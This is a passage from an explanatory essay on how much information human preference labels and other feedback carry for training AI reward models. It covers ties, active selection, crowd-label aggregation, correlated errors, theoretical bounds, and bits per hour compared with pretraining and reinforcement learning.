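Some scales use one option for both a tie, which means the overseer judged the answers about equal, and "don't know", which means the overseer is unsure. The middle level in Afsharrad and colleagues' framework covers both. A learner that treats every such label as a tie will miss any flaw that the overseer couldn't assess.

An overseer who admits to not knowing keeps guesses out of the data, like the listener who says which answers were guesses. Suppose an overseer can judge 40% of pairs with 90% accuracy and has to guess on the rest. If forced to choose on every pair, the overseer's answers will be right 66% of the time and carry 0.08 bits each. With a "don't know" button, the average rises to 0.21 bits per pair, including the pairs the overseer declines to judge.

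Real ties also contain information. Liu and colleagues trained reward models on 32,768 simulated labels with different proportions of ties. Making half of the labels ties raised one model's accuracy on familiar data from 93.6% to 95.3%, but slightly lowered its accuracy on an unfamiliar benchmark, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Training on only ties failed because a model can fit every tie by giving all answers the same score.

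Developers sometimes discard weak preferences, which wastes the time overseers spent reading both answers. According to Liu and colleagues, the Llama 3 team collected four grades of preference but merged the top two and discarded the others.

### Labels the learner can predict

A learner that has seen many comparisons may have a good idea which answer the overseer should choose. The options are then no longer equally likely, and a label that confirms the learner's guess adds little information. The table shows how much information a label gives the learner about which answer is better.

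| Learner's confidence in one answer | Bits from a perfect overseer | Bits from an overseer with 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 75% | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.01 |

When the learner is already 90% confident in one of the two answers, a label from the less accurate overseer carries 0.10 bits, compared with 0.28 in the earlier yes/no example. The label also can't change which answer the learner prefers, because if the overseer picks the other answer, the learner should lower its confidence in its preferred answer only from 90% to 69%.

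These figures hold only if the learner's confidence matches its accuracy. A reward model that is 90% sure of its choices but right only 60% of the time can learn much more from labels than the amount in the 90% row.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Predictable labels carry little information, so a developer can try to get more from each hour of human work through active selection, which means asking about pairs the learner is uncertain about. With an overseer who is 80% accurate, a pair that the learner considers evenly matched yields more than two and a half times as many bits as one where the learner is 90% sure of the answer.

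In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) tested several methods on 100 simulated items with known values. Swiss InfoGain, which borrows from chess tournaments, did best with small and medium numbers of comparisons. It pairs items at random in the first round, updates their scores, and then chooses pairs whose results are hardest to predict. It stops when no informative pairs are left, on average after fewer than 2,500 comparisons. The standard approach, which fits a Bradley–Terry model to random pairs, needed more than 17,500 to do better.

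That is a sevenfold reduction, but no people took part, and the task was to estimate 100 fixed values. A reward model has to score answers that were not in its training data. Swiss InfoGain also needs the results of each round before it can choose the next pairs, whereas a developer can prepare random pairs in advance.

A result can be hard to predict because the learner can't yet tell which answer is better, or because it has already learned that they are equally good. In the second case, the label will be close to a coin toss and teach the learner almost nothing. Swiss InfoGain's rule, which favours pairs with a predicted chance near 50%, doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

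Close pairs are also harder for people to judge. If an overseer's accuracy falls from 80% on ordinary pairs to below about 69% on evenly matched ones, labels on the evenly matched pairs carry less information than labels on ordinary pairs where the learner is already 90% sure. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows mathematically that learning is more efficient when the differences in quality are large and the comparisons are well connected. If nobody compares answers in one group with answers in another, labels within the groups can't show which group is better, however many there are.

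Tests on real models have been less encouraging than the simulation. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used AI judges to train language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Active selection was no better than random selection overall and took about 20 times as long per training cycle, though it prevented some collapses in the general ability of one small model. However, the method first chose prompts with unpredictable answers, then picked the answer pairs whose implied scores differed most. The model could already predict those labels best, so the experiment did not test a preference for uncertain pairs. The extra computing time would matter less if each label took a person several minutes.

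*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) presents an active method that did well on most tasks with simulated labels. With crowd-sourced human labels, no active method beat its random counterpart. The method assumes a single annotator, so it may have treated disagreements within the crowd as uncertainty that more labels could resolve.

### Information in written feedback

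Written feedback has no N, but a language model gives a probability to each token in a text, and those probabilities measure how surprising the text is:

bits in the text = −Σ log₂ p(token | prompt and earlier tokens).

A token adds 1 bit if the model assigned it a probability of 50%, and about 10 bits if the probability was 1 in 1,000. At the rough rate of 1 bit per character for English, a 300-word demonstration contains about 1,500 bits. It might contain only half as many for a model that has the prompt in context and has already been trained on the subject. There seem to be no published measurements of how many bits demonstrations contain for the models trained on them.

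Most of those bits may be unrelated to what makes the answer good. Suppose a model assigns a 50% probability to a medicine being safe to take with alcohol, and a doctor writes 300 words explaining that it isn't. The text supplies 1 bit on that question. Many of the other bits reflect the doctor's choice of words, examples and order, which would differ for another doctor with the same opinion.

The mutual information between a written demonstration X and the target is H(X) − H(X | target) bits. The second term measures how much the text can still vary when the writer knows exactly what a good answer requires. If H(X) is 1,500 bits and there are 2¹⁴⁵⁰ equally likely ways to write such an answer, the demonstration carries 50 bits about the target. Some of the wording is part of the target, since developers care about tone and clarity, and how much depends on what they want to teach.

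A developer could estimate the useful part by asking two people to answer the same prompt independently. The first answer should make the second easier for the model to predict, and the number of bits saved is an estimate of the information the two answers share. If the writers have nothing in common except the target, this shared information is a lower bound on the information the first answer carries about the target. Shared habits of style would inflate the estimate.

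A criticism can supply more information than a comparison, which carries at most one bit. Suppose a reviewer writes that the third paragraph has the wrong date and that the treaty dates from 1648. If the model assigned equal probability to the error being in each of 20 sentences, and to each of 50 possible dates, the correction supplies about 10 bits, although the text of the correction might contain 80 bits or more.

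Marking passages falls between a comparison and free text. Annotators in CH-Wang and colleagues' study marked about ten passages per pair of answers. If a pair contained 60 sentences and each mark covered one sentence, an annotator could choose the ten in about 75 billion ways, which is 36 bits. Labeling each one as liked or disliked would add 10 bits, for a total of 46. Annotators probably supply far fewer bits than this, because those who agree about an answer's faults may still mark different sentences.

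## Combining many unreliable judgements

A developer with many overseers can have several of them judge the same pair of answers, or give each of them different pairs and let the reward model resolve the contradictions. At 75% accuracy a judgement carries 0.189 bits, so in theory 5.3 judgements contain enough information to settle one comparison. Practical methods need more judgements than this, and no number is enough if overseers tend to make the same mistakes.

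### Why overseers can't use Shannon's codes

According to Shannon's coding theorem, a sender can make errors as rare as desired at any rate below a channel's capacity, but not above it. Repeating every message also makes errors rare, but each further reduction takes more repeats, so the rate falls towards zero. With a good code, the number of channel uses per bit stays close to 5.3, and the sender makes errors rarer by encoding longer blocks of messages together.

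Codes achieve this by making each transmitted symbol depend on several message bits. For example, a sender can follow three bits with a fourth that shows whether the number of 1s among them is odd. If one of the four arrives wrong, the check fails. Practical codes use many overlapping checks, which let the receiver locate the error as well as detect it.

A sender can calculate these checks because it already knows the message. Nobody knows which answers are better until someone judges them, so the developer would have to ask an overseer whether the left-hand answer is better in an odd number of these three pairs. The overseer would have to judge all three pairs to reply, which takes three times as long as judging one. With 75% accuracy on each pair, the reply would be right only 56% of the time and would carry about 0.01 bits.

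The usual alternative is to ask several people the same simple question, which in coding theory is a repetition code. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard model of crowd labelling as a channel with one input, the true label, and many outputs, each a labeller's noisy version of it.

### The cost of repetition

The table shows what a majority vote achieves when each labeller is 75% accurate and their errors are independent.

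| Labels per pair | Accuracy of the majority | Bits in the verdict | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 84.4% | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 89.6% | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 95.1% | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 19 | 99.1% | 0.93 | 0.05 |

Three labels on three different pairs carry 0.57 bits in total. Three labels on one pair carry only 0.45 bits, even if the developer keeps the full vote count, because the second and third labels partly repeat the first. Keeping only the majority verdict reduces this to 0.37 bits, because the verdict doesn't show whether the vote was 3–0, which is right 96% of the time, or 2–1, which is right only 75% of the time.

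The error rate of a majority vote falls roughly exponentially as labellers are added. Beyond 19 labellers, each tenfold reduction in errors takes about 15 more.

Developers can use fewer labels by stopping early on clear cases. Each extra vote in an answer's lead triples the odds that it is correct, so a four-vote lead gives odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8% accuracy. Asking until one answer leads by four takes an average of 7.8 labels per pair, compared with 17 for a fixed-size panel of the same accuracy.

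### Weighting labellers by skill

A majority vote gives every labeller equal weight, so weaker labellers can outvote a better one. Suppose one labeller is 90% accurate and two are 60% accurate. Their majority is right 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to use the first labeller alone.

If errors are independent, the best weight for a vote in a two-way choice is log[P/(1 − P)], where P is the labeller's accuracy. With natural logarithms, the strong labeller's vote has a weight of 2.2 and each of the others has 0.4, so the others can't outvote the strong labeller even if they all agree. In a larger group, six labellers with a weight of 0.4 could do so if they agreed.

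The developer can estimate P without an answer key by looking at who agrees with whom. If labellers 1 and 2 agree on a fraction A₁₂ of pairs, and their errors are independent, then

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2P₁ − 1)(2P₂ − 1).

Three labellers give three such equations for three unknown accuracies. In the example, the strong labeller agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and they agree with each other 52% of the time. The solution is

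(2P₁ − 1)² = (0.16 × 0.16)/0.04 = 0.64,

so P₁ is 90%. The equations also have a mirror-image solution in which P₁ is 10% and the others are 40% accurate, so the developer has to assume that labellers do better than chance.

Dawid and Skene published a general version of this idea in the late 1970s. Their method estimates how often each labeller mistakes each option for each of the others, so it can handle people who recognise some options better than others. The algorithm starts with a set of labels, such as the majority verdicts, and uses them to estimate each labeller's errors. It then uses those estimates to recalculate the labels, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing much, though a bad starting set can lead to a poor solution.

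Ibrahim and colleagues list its error rates on three datasets labelled by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

| Dataset | Items | Labellers | Errors, majority vote | Errors, Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 19,033 | 762 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Bluebird | 108 | 39 | 21.3% | 12.0% |
| RTE | 800 | 164 | 10.3% | 7.3% |

Weighting removed between a seventh and nearly half of the errors. Other methods that estimate skill were less dependable, and one got 49% of the RTE labels wrong, about as bad as guessing between the two options.

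### The lowest possible cost

How few labels could any method manage with? Lahouti and Hassibi (2016), in *Fundamental Limits of Budget-Fidelity Trade-off in Label Crowdsourcing*, treat each worker as a noisy channel and the design of the questions as the code. For equally likely labels and workers of unknown skill, they find that the minimum number of questions per item is

(bits in a label of the desired accuracy) / (bits in one worker's answer).

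Lahouti and Hassibi's minimum number of labels per item is the information needed for the target accuracy divided by the information each label supplies. The Wolpaw formula, in different notation, gives both quantities, using the workers' average accuracy for the second. Lahouti and Hassibi count questions rather than hours, so they don't calculate a Wolpaw rate, but their result supports using the formula for human labels. If workers are 75% accurate, reaching 99% accuracy takes at least 0.919/0.189, or 4.9, labels per item, while a majority vote takes 19.

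When the developer knows each worker's skill, the information per answer is the average of the workers' individual bits. Suppose half the workers are always right and half guess. Their average accuracy is 75%, and if the developer doesn't know their skills, the limit is again 4.9 labels. If the developer knows who guesses, an answer is worth half a bit on average and the limit falls to 1.8 labels. Estimating each worker's skill, as Dawid and Skene do, brings the limit closer to the lower figure.

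Simple repetition doesn't reach the lower limit either. Once the guessers are identified, an item can go wrong only if all its labels happened to come from guessers. Getting the error rate below 1% still takes six labels per item.

The limit is more reliable as a minimum than as a target that can be reached. Lahouti and Hassibi prove that some set of questions comes arbitrarily close to it. But their proof assumes that a worker's error rate is the same for every question, and they leave question difficulty to future work. That assumption fails badly in the check on three pairs.

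They also analyse a combined question that people might answer well, in which a worker sees several items at once and sorts them into groups. Three items can be sorted into two categories in only four consistent ways. Three separate same-or-different questions have eight combinations of answers, half of them contradictory, so the sorting format rules out some mistakes. By their rule of thumb, a question about three items is worth up to 1.5 times the price of a question about two. That would save money on photographs, because people take them in at a glance. With text, a third item of similar length would increase an overseer's reading time by about half, and the saving would disappear.

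### When everyone makes the same mistake

All these figures assume that labellers err independently. Suppose instead that 15% of pairs contain a flaw that misleads nine labellers in ten, and that labellers are right 86.5% of the time on the rest. Each person's overall accuracy is still 75%, but a majority vote of three is 81% accurate instead of 84%, a vote of five 83% instead of 90%, and a vote of 19 85% instead of 99%. Adding more labellers can't raise accuracy above 85%, because the majority is almost certain to be wrong on the misleading pairs.

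*Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a committee grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases on which its members are more likely to be wrong than right. Accuracy isn't limited just because members find the same cases hard. If every member is 90% accurate on half the pairs and 60% accurate on the other half, their errors are correlated, but the majority of a large enough committee still gets every pair right.

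Researchers often summarise correlated errors as an effective number of independent voters,

n/[1 + (n − 1)γ],

where n is the number of voters and γ the average correlation between their errors. At γ = 0.1, a thousand voters count as about ten. This number describes how much the vote share fluctuates, and it can be a poor guide to accuracy. In the example with 90% and 60% accuracy, γ is 0.12, so even an unlimited crowd counts as only about eight voters. Eight or nine independent voters would be right about 95% of the time, but the actual crowd approaches 100%.

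Recent measurements of this kind come mostly from AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, which no vote among them could have corrected. Independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten other judges are worth 3.5 independent votes, and reports that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. If ten such judges each label the same 100 pairs, a developer who treats the 1,000 votes as independent will calculate error bars about 1.7 times too narrow.

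People may share fewer errors than AI models trained on similar text, but the majority vote of Jain and colleagues' raters was still right less often than it would have been if their errors had been independent.

Weighting labellers by estimated skill can make shared errors worse. In the example with the misleading pairs, an expert who is never wrong disagrees with the crowd on 15% of pairs and so appears to be 85% accurate. An ordinary labeller, who is misled by the same flaws as everyone else, matches the crowd 87% of the time. An algorithm that estimates skill from agreement will therefore give the expert less weight than the ordinary labellers. A few pairs with known answers would expose the problem, provided some of them are misleading pairs.

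If some labellers share a weakness that others don't, the developer can look for clusters of people who make the same mistakes and treat each cluster as a single source. Ibrahim and colleagues report that this improved accuracy in a simulation with 80 labellers in four groups. This grouping prevents 50 people with the same training from outvoting 10 with better training, but it can't help when all the groups have the same weakness.

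### Learning across pairs

A reward model can learn to rank answers correctly even when some of its training labels are wrong. Suppose a developer collects one label on each of 1,000 pairs in which one answer cites its sources and the other doesn't, and the answer with sources is always better. Overseers with 75% accuracy choose the better answer in about 750 pairs. A reward model trained on these labels can learn to score answers with sources higher, and will then rank all 1,000 pairs correctly, including the 250 or so that the overseers got wrong. This helps explain why random label swaps did so little damage to Shen and colleagues' reward models.

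Labels on different pairs that share a feature provide some of the redundancy of an error-correcting code, without the overseers having to encode anything. The labels all bear on the same rule, so the model can use each one to check the others. Labelling new pairs also provides more information than relabelling old ones and exposes the model to more kinds of answer. Ibrahim and colleagues report that training a model directly on everyone's raw labels often works better than first settling on one label per item, possibly because the model can use the items' content to detect wrong labels.

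Labelling the same pair several times still makes sense when the choice depends on an isolated fact. If one answer dates a treaty to 1648 and the other to 1658, labels on pairs about cooking won't help decide between them. Repeated labelling also makes sense for a test set, which needs trustworthy labels on individual items because mistakes would distort every later measurement.

Shared errors, like the preference for longer answers, don't average out across pairs. If overseers prefer a confident wrong answer to an honest "I'm not sure" in 70% of cases, the reward model will learn to favour false confidence, because the labels look the same as they would if the confident answer were better and overseers had misjudged 30% of cases.

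### Do human errors set a limit that more labels can't pass?

Three recent theories address this question, and they reach different answers mainly because they make different assumptions about what the labels have in common.

In Cao's model, what people want first passes through judgement, which turns it into an internal opinion, and then through expression, which turns the opinion into feedback. Each stage has a limited capacity, and the smaller of the two, C, limits how much the feedback can reveal. Suppose there are M equally likely targets, each calling for a different action, and that a wrong action costs at least L. By Fano's inequality, the average loss is then at least

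L × [1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M],

with C in bits. If there are 1,024 possible standards of quality and C is 0.189 bits, a learner will choose the wrong one at least 88% of the time.

The number of labels doesn't appear in this formula, and Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot overcome the limit. But the learner in the proof receives only one message about its target. Cao also considers datasets with many labels, where the total information grows with the number of labels, but each label comes with a new target, so the learner still receives only one message about each target.

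The conclusion changes if all the labels concern the same target. With m labels whose errors are independent, the total information can reach m × C, and the bound becomes

L × [1 − (mC + 1)/log₂ M].

In the example it reaches zero at 48 labels. The formula gives only a minimum, so 48 may not be enough. Suppose the developer can identify the right standard with ten yes/no questions, each of which halves the list. If 33 people answer each question with 75% accuracy, the majority gets all ten right about 99% of the time. That takes 330 labels, whereas Cao's formula would seem to imply that no number of labels is enough.

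Cao's claim therefore depends on having one message per target. It fits a user's one-off wish, which nobody else's labels can reveal, but not a standard of quality that applies to every comparison, which is what developers usually want a reward model to learn. The claim would hold for a fixed target if every label came from the same flawed opinion, for instance because all the overseers followed the same bad guideline, since the labels could then reveal no more about the target than the guideline did. But Cao excludes that case by assuming that the judgements are independent.

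Rodriguez Dominguez argues that whenever human feedback doesn't fully reveal the target, a learner will make some minimum amount of error even with unlimited data. The main theorem assumes that all information about the target comes from people, that training finds whatever scores best by human judgement, and that this is not what is actually best. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions.

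The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on the last assumption, which incomplete feedback doesn't guarantee. If two-way labels are right 75% of the time on every pair, with random errors, each label loses 81% of the information about which answer is better, yet the answer that most people prefer is still the better one. A learner with enough data and a suitable model can then match the target exactly, so the minimum error is zero. In the example with misleading pairs, however, a learner that reproduces the majority's verdicts will always be wrong on 15% of pairs. The theorem describes shared errors well, but it doesn't show that human feedback must contain them.

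Rodriguez Dominguez's experiments are inconclusive. Reward models trained on 1,000 real human preferences predicted other human preferences with 40% to 44% accuracy, which is worse than chance and suggests a fault in the training or the test. Accuracy was also still rising at 16,000 comparisons, the largest dataset used. The test measured agreement with people, so it couldn't show how far their preferences were from the truth.

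In another experiment, on school mathematics, accuracy rose from 70% with the human-style score alone to 98% when the developer gave an automatic check equal weight. The check compared each solution with the known answer, so it was bound to help. The result still illustrates a sound part of the theory, that an independent source of information, such as running a program or looking up a document, can remove errors that more human labels would repeat.

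Xing's bound adds up the information from all the labels. For M equally likely reward functions, the probability of choosing the wrong one is at least

1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ + 1)/log₂ M.

Here dₜ is the most evidence, in bits, that label t can give on average for the true reward function over any rival, given the earlier labels. The bound also holds when the developer chooses each question after seeing the previous answers.

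Each term depends on the earlier labels, so the sum doesn't count repeated information twice. If a second overseer copies the first, the second label adds nothing. Labels with independent errors keep adding information, so the minimum error eventually falls to zero, unlike in Cao's formula. Labels from overseers who can't see the relevant difference also add nothing, however many the developer collects.

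The bound is loose, though. For the 1,024 standards and 75% accuracy, it implies that a developer needs at least 12 labels to reduce the error rate to 1%. Using the 0.189 bits that each label can actually carry raises the minimum to 48, still far below the 330 that were enough in the example.

Xing derives a separate minimum for the number of independent labels needed to decide which answer in a single pair is better. The table compares this minimum with the number a majority vote needs, both at 99% accuracy.

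| Accuracy of one label | Xing's minimum | Labels needed by a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4 | 19 |
| 55% | 96 | about 540 |
| 51% | about 2,400 | about 13,500 |

The minimum is too low by a factor of five or six throughout, but it does show how quickly the number of judgements needed rises as flaws get harder to notice. Detecting barely noticeable flaws by voting therefore becomes impractical long before it becomes impossible. One person would need about 169 hours to make 13,500 judgements on a single pair of answers, at 45 seconds each.

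## Estimated bits per hour, and what training needs

An overseer who takes 45 seconds over each comparison and is right 75% of the time supplies about 15 bits an hour. The hourly rate is B, the bits per judgement, times the number of judgements that fit in an hour:

bits per hour = B × 3,600/T,

where T is in seconds. Here that is 0.189 × 80. The table repeats the calculation for other kinds of feedback. Only the first row, for a brain-computer interface (BCI), rests on a published bit rate.

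| Task | N | P | T | Bits per judgement | Bits per hour | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a BCI cursor (best user) | 4 | 88–94% | 5.5 s | 1.3–1.6 | 840–1,030 | McFarland and colleagues |
| Picking the bar closer to a target angle | 2 | about 82% | 1.4–2.2 s | 0.33 | 540–850 | Xing |
| Comparing two chat answers | 2 | 70–84% | 45 s–2 min | 0.12–0.36 | 4–29 | Several studies |
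| Comparing two long answers about a document | 2 | 70–84% (assumed) | 7 min | 0.12–0.36 | 1–3 | CH-Wang and colleagues (T) |
| Checking a program by hand | 2 | 54–69% | up to 10 min | 0.005–0.10 | 0.03–0.6 | Wen and colleagues |
| Comparing professional work | 2 | 71–82% | over 1 hour | 0.13–0.33 | at most 0.13–0.33 | Patwardhan and colleagues |
| Writing a 300-word ideal answer | no fixed number | – | 30 min (assumed) | 1–50 about the target | 2–100 | Illustrative |

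The row for chat answers combines results from different tasks. The 70% comes from people judging disputed factual claims, and the 84% is what InstructGPT's agreement rate implies if labellers' errors are independent. The 45 seconds comes from a small trial. The 2 minutes allows for reading two 200-word answers at 238 words a minute, with 20 seconds left to decide. Real overseers may not read both answers in full. *Howzat?* (2024) timed people choosing the better of two hints for beginner programmers and found that they probably didn't read most hints in full, although they saw the same hints several times and may have recognised them.

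For professional work, 71% is the agreement between experts, and 82% is the accuracy that agreement would imply if their errors were independent. Both are probably too high, because a tie earned half credit. For programs, the range runs from people's accuracy after the model's training to their accuracy before it. At 60% accuracy, which is within that range, 10-minute checks supply 0.17 bits an hour, so one bit takes nearly six hours.

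The last row is little more than a guess. A 300-word answer contains about 1,500 bits, or 3,000 an hour at the assumed pace, but it is unknown how many of them concern the target. The 1 and 50 bits come from the earlier invented examples. A writer who also has to list what makes the answer ideal may need several hours per task, which would lower the rate further.

### Why a cursor outpaces a careful judge

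The best cursor user reached 17.09 bits a minute in one experiment and 14.07 in another with the same trial length. Either rate is more than 50 times that of the overseer who supplies 15 bits an hour. The rates differ because the BCI user had nothing to work out. The computer chose a target and displayed only that one, and the trial measured how well the user's intention reached the machine. The experimenters learned nothing new about the target from those bits, since their own computer had picked it. An overseer, by contrast, spends nearly all of T forming the intention.

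The interface has little effect on how many bits the overseer supplies. Replacing the mouse with the same cursor would lower the rate from 15 bits an hour to 12. With two targets, the best user's rate of 8.85 bits a minute implies about 97% accuracy. Adding the 5.5-second trial would lengthen each comparison from 45 to 50.5 seconds, and the cursor's errors would lower overall accuracy from 75% to 73.5%. A perfect interface would raise the rate by less than the cursor lowers it, because a mouse click takes only about a second.

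People judging tilted bars had to decide for themselves, but they could do so at a glance. At 2 seconds per judgement, they supplied about 600 bits an hour, before allowing for rest breaks. This is close to the BCI user's rate because the task required almost no reading.

### Which input matters most

When accuracy on two-way choices is near chance, doubling its margin over 50% raises the hourly rate as much as cutting the time per choice to a quarter, because B grows with the square of that margin. The table shows how many times larger the hourly rate becomes when one input moves from its worst to its best value.

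| Task | N | P | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCI cursor (best user) | 1.9 (two targets to four) | 1.2 | 2.2 (1-second crossing to 2) |
| Tilted bars | – | over 15 (between people, on the closest pairs) | 1.6 |
| Chat answers | 1.5 (adding "much" or "slightly" better) | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Programs | – | 19 | 2 (if people need only half the limit) |
| Professional work | – | 2.5 | 2 (two hours to one) |

The BCI figures for T include the change in accuracy that came with a longer crossing, because crossing time and accuracy can't vary separately. The 1.5 for chat answers comes from the earlier example of an overseer whose "much better" verdicts are more reliable than their other verdicts.

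Accuracy matters most for programs, where people are barely better than guessing. Raising accuracy from 60% to 65% more than doubles the rate, from 0.17 to 0.40 bits an hour. To get the same gain from speed alone, a developer would have to cut the checking time from 10 minutes to just over 4. For chat answers, time and accuracy matter about equally, so a developer needs to measure both. For written answers, uncertainty about what share of the bits is useful far outweighs everything else.

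### A year's work and a workforce

An overseer who spends 1,800 hours a year on chat comparisons, at 15 bits an hour, supplies about 27,000 bits. That is 3.4 kilobytes, enough to store 3,400 characters of plain text. The full range for chat answers, 4 to 29 bits an hour, gives roughly 6,000 to 52,000 bits a year.

There seems to be no public count of people who make comparisons for AI training. For a sense of scale, The Star reported in 2026 that Mercor had 30,000 contractors. If each worked 1,800 hours a year, the total would be 54 million hours, but at the advertised hourly rates, Mercor's payments cover only 3.7 to 32 million hours a year. If the contractors spent all of those hours on chat comparisons, they would supply 55 to 490 million bits a year. Many of them do other work, so this is an estimate of what such a workforce could supply.

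Repeated labels and shared errors reduce the total. If three people label every pair and shared errors limit the majority vote to 81% accuracy, as in the earlier example with misleading pairs, each verdict carries 0.30 bits, or 0.10 bits per label instead of 0.19. The total then falls to roughly 30 to 260 million bits a year, or 4 to 33 megabytes.

The discount can be far larger for a general question, such as whether a confident answer is better than a cautious one. If the errors of 30,000 people have an average correlation of 0.1, their combined vote varies as much as a vote among ten independent people. A workforce can therefore supply millions of bits about individual pairs while the developer is still wrong about a rule that applies to all of them.

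Lambert says that developers also throw labels away because of quality problems, and expect to discard a larger share of the early batches. He puts a smaller preference-data contract at about $500,000. Spent entirely on labour at $45 an hour, that would buy about 11,000 hours and 170,000 bits, at $3 a bit. A lawyer paid $400 an hour to compare professional work at the pace of GDPval's experts would cost more than $1,200 a bit.

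### Pretraining and pass-or-fail rewards

Models receive far more bits from text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model predicts each token and then sees the actual one. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates how much information a token can provide. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Allowing for how common each token is brings this down to about 11. Once pretraining is well under way, the model can predict so much from context that each token provides only about 3 bits.

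In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. If the only reward is pass or fail, an attempt yields at most 1 bit, however long it is. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for an attempt at a hard reasoning problem, and a million for a long software task. He concludes that RL provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information than pretraining for the same amount of training.

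His arithmetic is correct, though the range he gives may be low. At 3 bits a token, pretraining provides 30,000 times as much information per token as RL with 10,000-token attempts, and 3 million times as much as RL with million-token attempts. His cross-check is weaker. He estimates that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters, which take up 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on 10¹³ tokens. That gives 3 bits of storage per token, but only if each parameter is stored in about 32 bits. With 16-bit parameters, it would be 1.6 bits per token. Neither figure measures how much the model learned.

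An RL attempt yields a full bit only when the model passes half the time. At a 10% pass rate it yields at most 0.47 bits, and at 1% only 0.08. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that made eight attempts at each of several hard mathematics problems. In about 70% of training steps every attempt failed, and the model learned nothing from them. In the steps with both passes and failures, about half the attempts passed. An attempt therefore supplied at most 0.3 bits on average.

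Seeing the right answer always teaches at least as much as hearing whether one guess was right. With four equally likely answers, seeing the right one gives 2 bits, while hearing whether a guess was right gives 0.81 on average. People sometimes claim that RL teaches more once the pass rate exceeds 50%, because they compare −log₂ p, the surprise when an answer with probability p turns out to be right, with H(p), the average information in a pass-or-fail result. This comparison is invalid because −log₂ p is the surprise of a single outcome, while H(p) is an average over both.

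Partial credit can carry more information than a pass or fail, just as graded preferences can carry more than a plain choice. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which models drew boxes around objects in photographs. One model earned more reward the better its box fitted, while others earned a reward only if the fit passed a threshold. On the strictest test, the model with the graded reward succeeded about 39% of the time, compared with 24% for the model trained with a high threshold and 2% for the one trained with a low threshold. More attempts did not close the gap. The graded model was also trained with a different method, which may explain some of its lead.

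Where computers can check the answer, they can supply far more feedback than people, even at one bit per attempt. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* counts 320,000 bits in a training run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each, and 5.3 million bits for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that learned from 5.3 million attempts. These are maximum figures, but an overseer would need 12 working years to supply the first and nearly 200 to supply the second.

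### Few bits, well aimed

Ord warns that these figures are upper bounds and that some bits are more valuable than others. Success at a task is nearly always relevant to that task, unlike the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, which rarely matters. He suspects that RL's lack of bits limits the breadth of what a model learns more than its depth.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that RL often produces strong gains within ten training steps, which pretraining could hardly do. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, token by token, supplies many more bits than RL but works less well. The essay argues that nearly all of those extra bits concern incidental wording and drown out the few that matter. It accepts that bits are scarce in RL, and gives this as the reason RL works only on models that can already do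 a task some of the time.

Experiments on very small updates support the idea that demonstrations contain mostly irrelevant bits. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on school mathematics but adjusted only 13 numbers, which occupy 26 bytes. RL raised the model's score from 76% to 91%. Training on demonstrations raised it to only 83%, or 84% with 120 adjustable numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that demonstrations don't show which features of an answer matter, so the model needs room to store them all. Part of RL's gain may have been easy to obtain, because in another of their tables the same model scores 88% before training.

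Human comparisons resemble RL rewards in this respect, since a label carries information only about quality when the overseer judges well. But the essay on RL's efficiency explicitly assumes that the reward is correct. If an overseer prefers longer answers, the labels are just as focused, but on length rather than quality.

### How many bits does training need?

Picking one of M equally likely behaviours takes log₂ M bits, which is about 10 bits for a thousand candidates and 40 for a trillion. At 15 bits an hour, supplying 40 bits would in theory take less than three hours. Settling 40 yes/no questions by majority vote instead, with a 99% chance of getting them all right, takes about 1,700 labels, or 21 hours.

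A model that already favours the right behaviour needs fewer bits from overseers. If it gives that behaviour a probability of 1/8, they need to supply only 3 bits. Pretraining text is full of reviews, advice, arguments and apologies, so a pretrained model may already contain a great deal of information about what people approve of. Overseers then have to select a behaviour the model can already produce. This is a good reason to doubt that the slowness of human feedback must limit training.

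In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured how much information such a selection takes by looking for the shortest program that could bring a pretrained model up to a given score. Some programs contained a few worked examples, compressed using the model, and others contained small changes to the model's parameters. The last column converts the program lengths to hours of chat comparisons at 15 bits an hour.

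| Task | Result | Program length | Equivalent human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 72.2% correct (untrained models: 2.6–29.6%) | 4,358 bits | 290 hours |
| English-to-French translation | quality score up from 22.6 to 34.4 | 3,992 bits | 265 hours |
| Following instructions | best score reached | about 10 million bits | about 370 working years |

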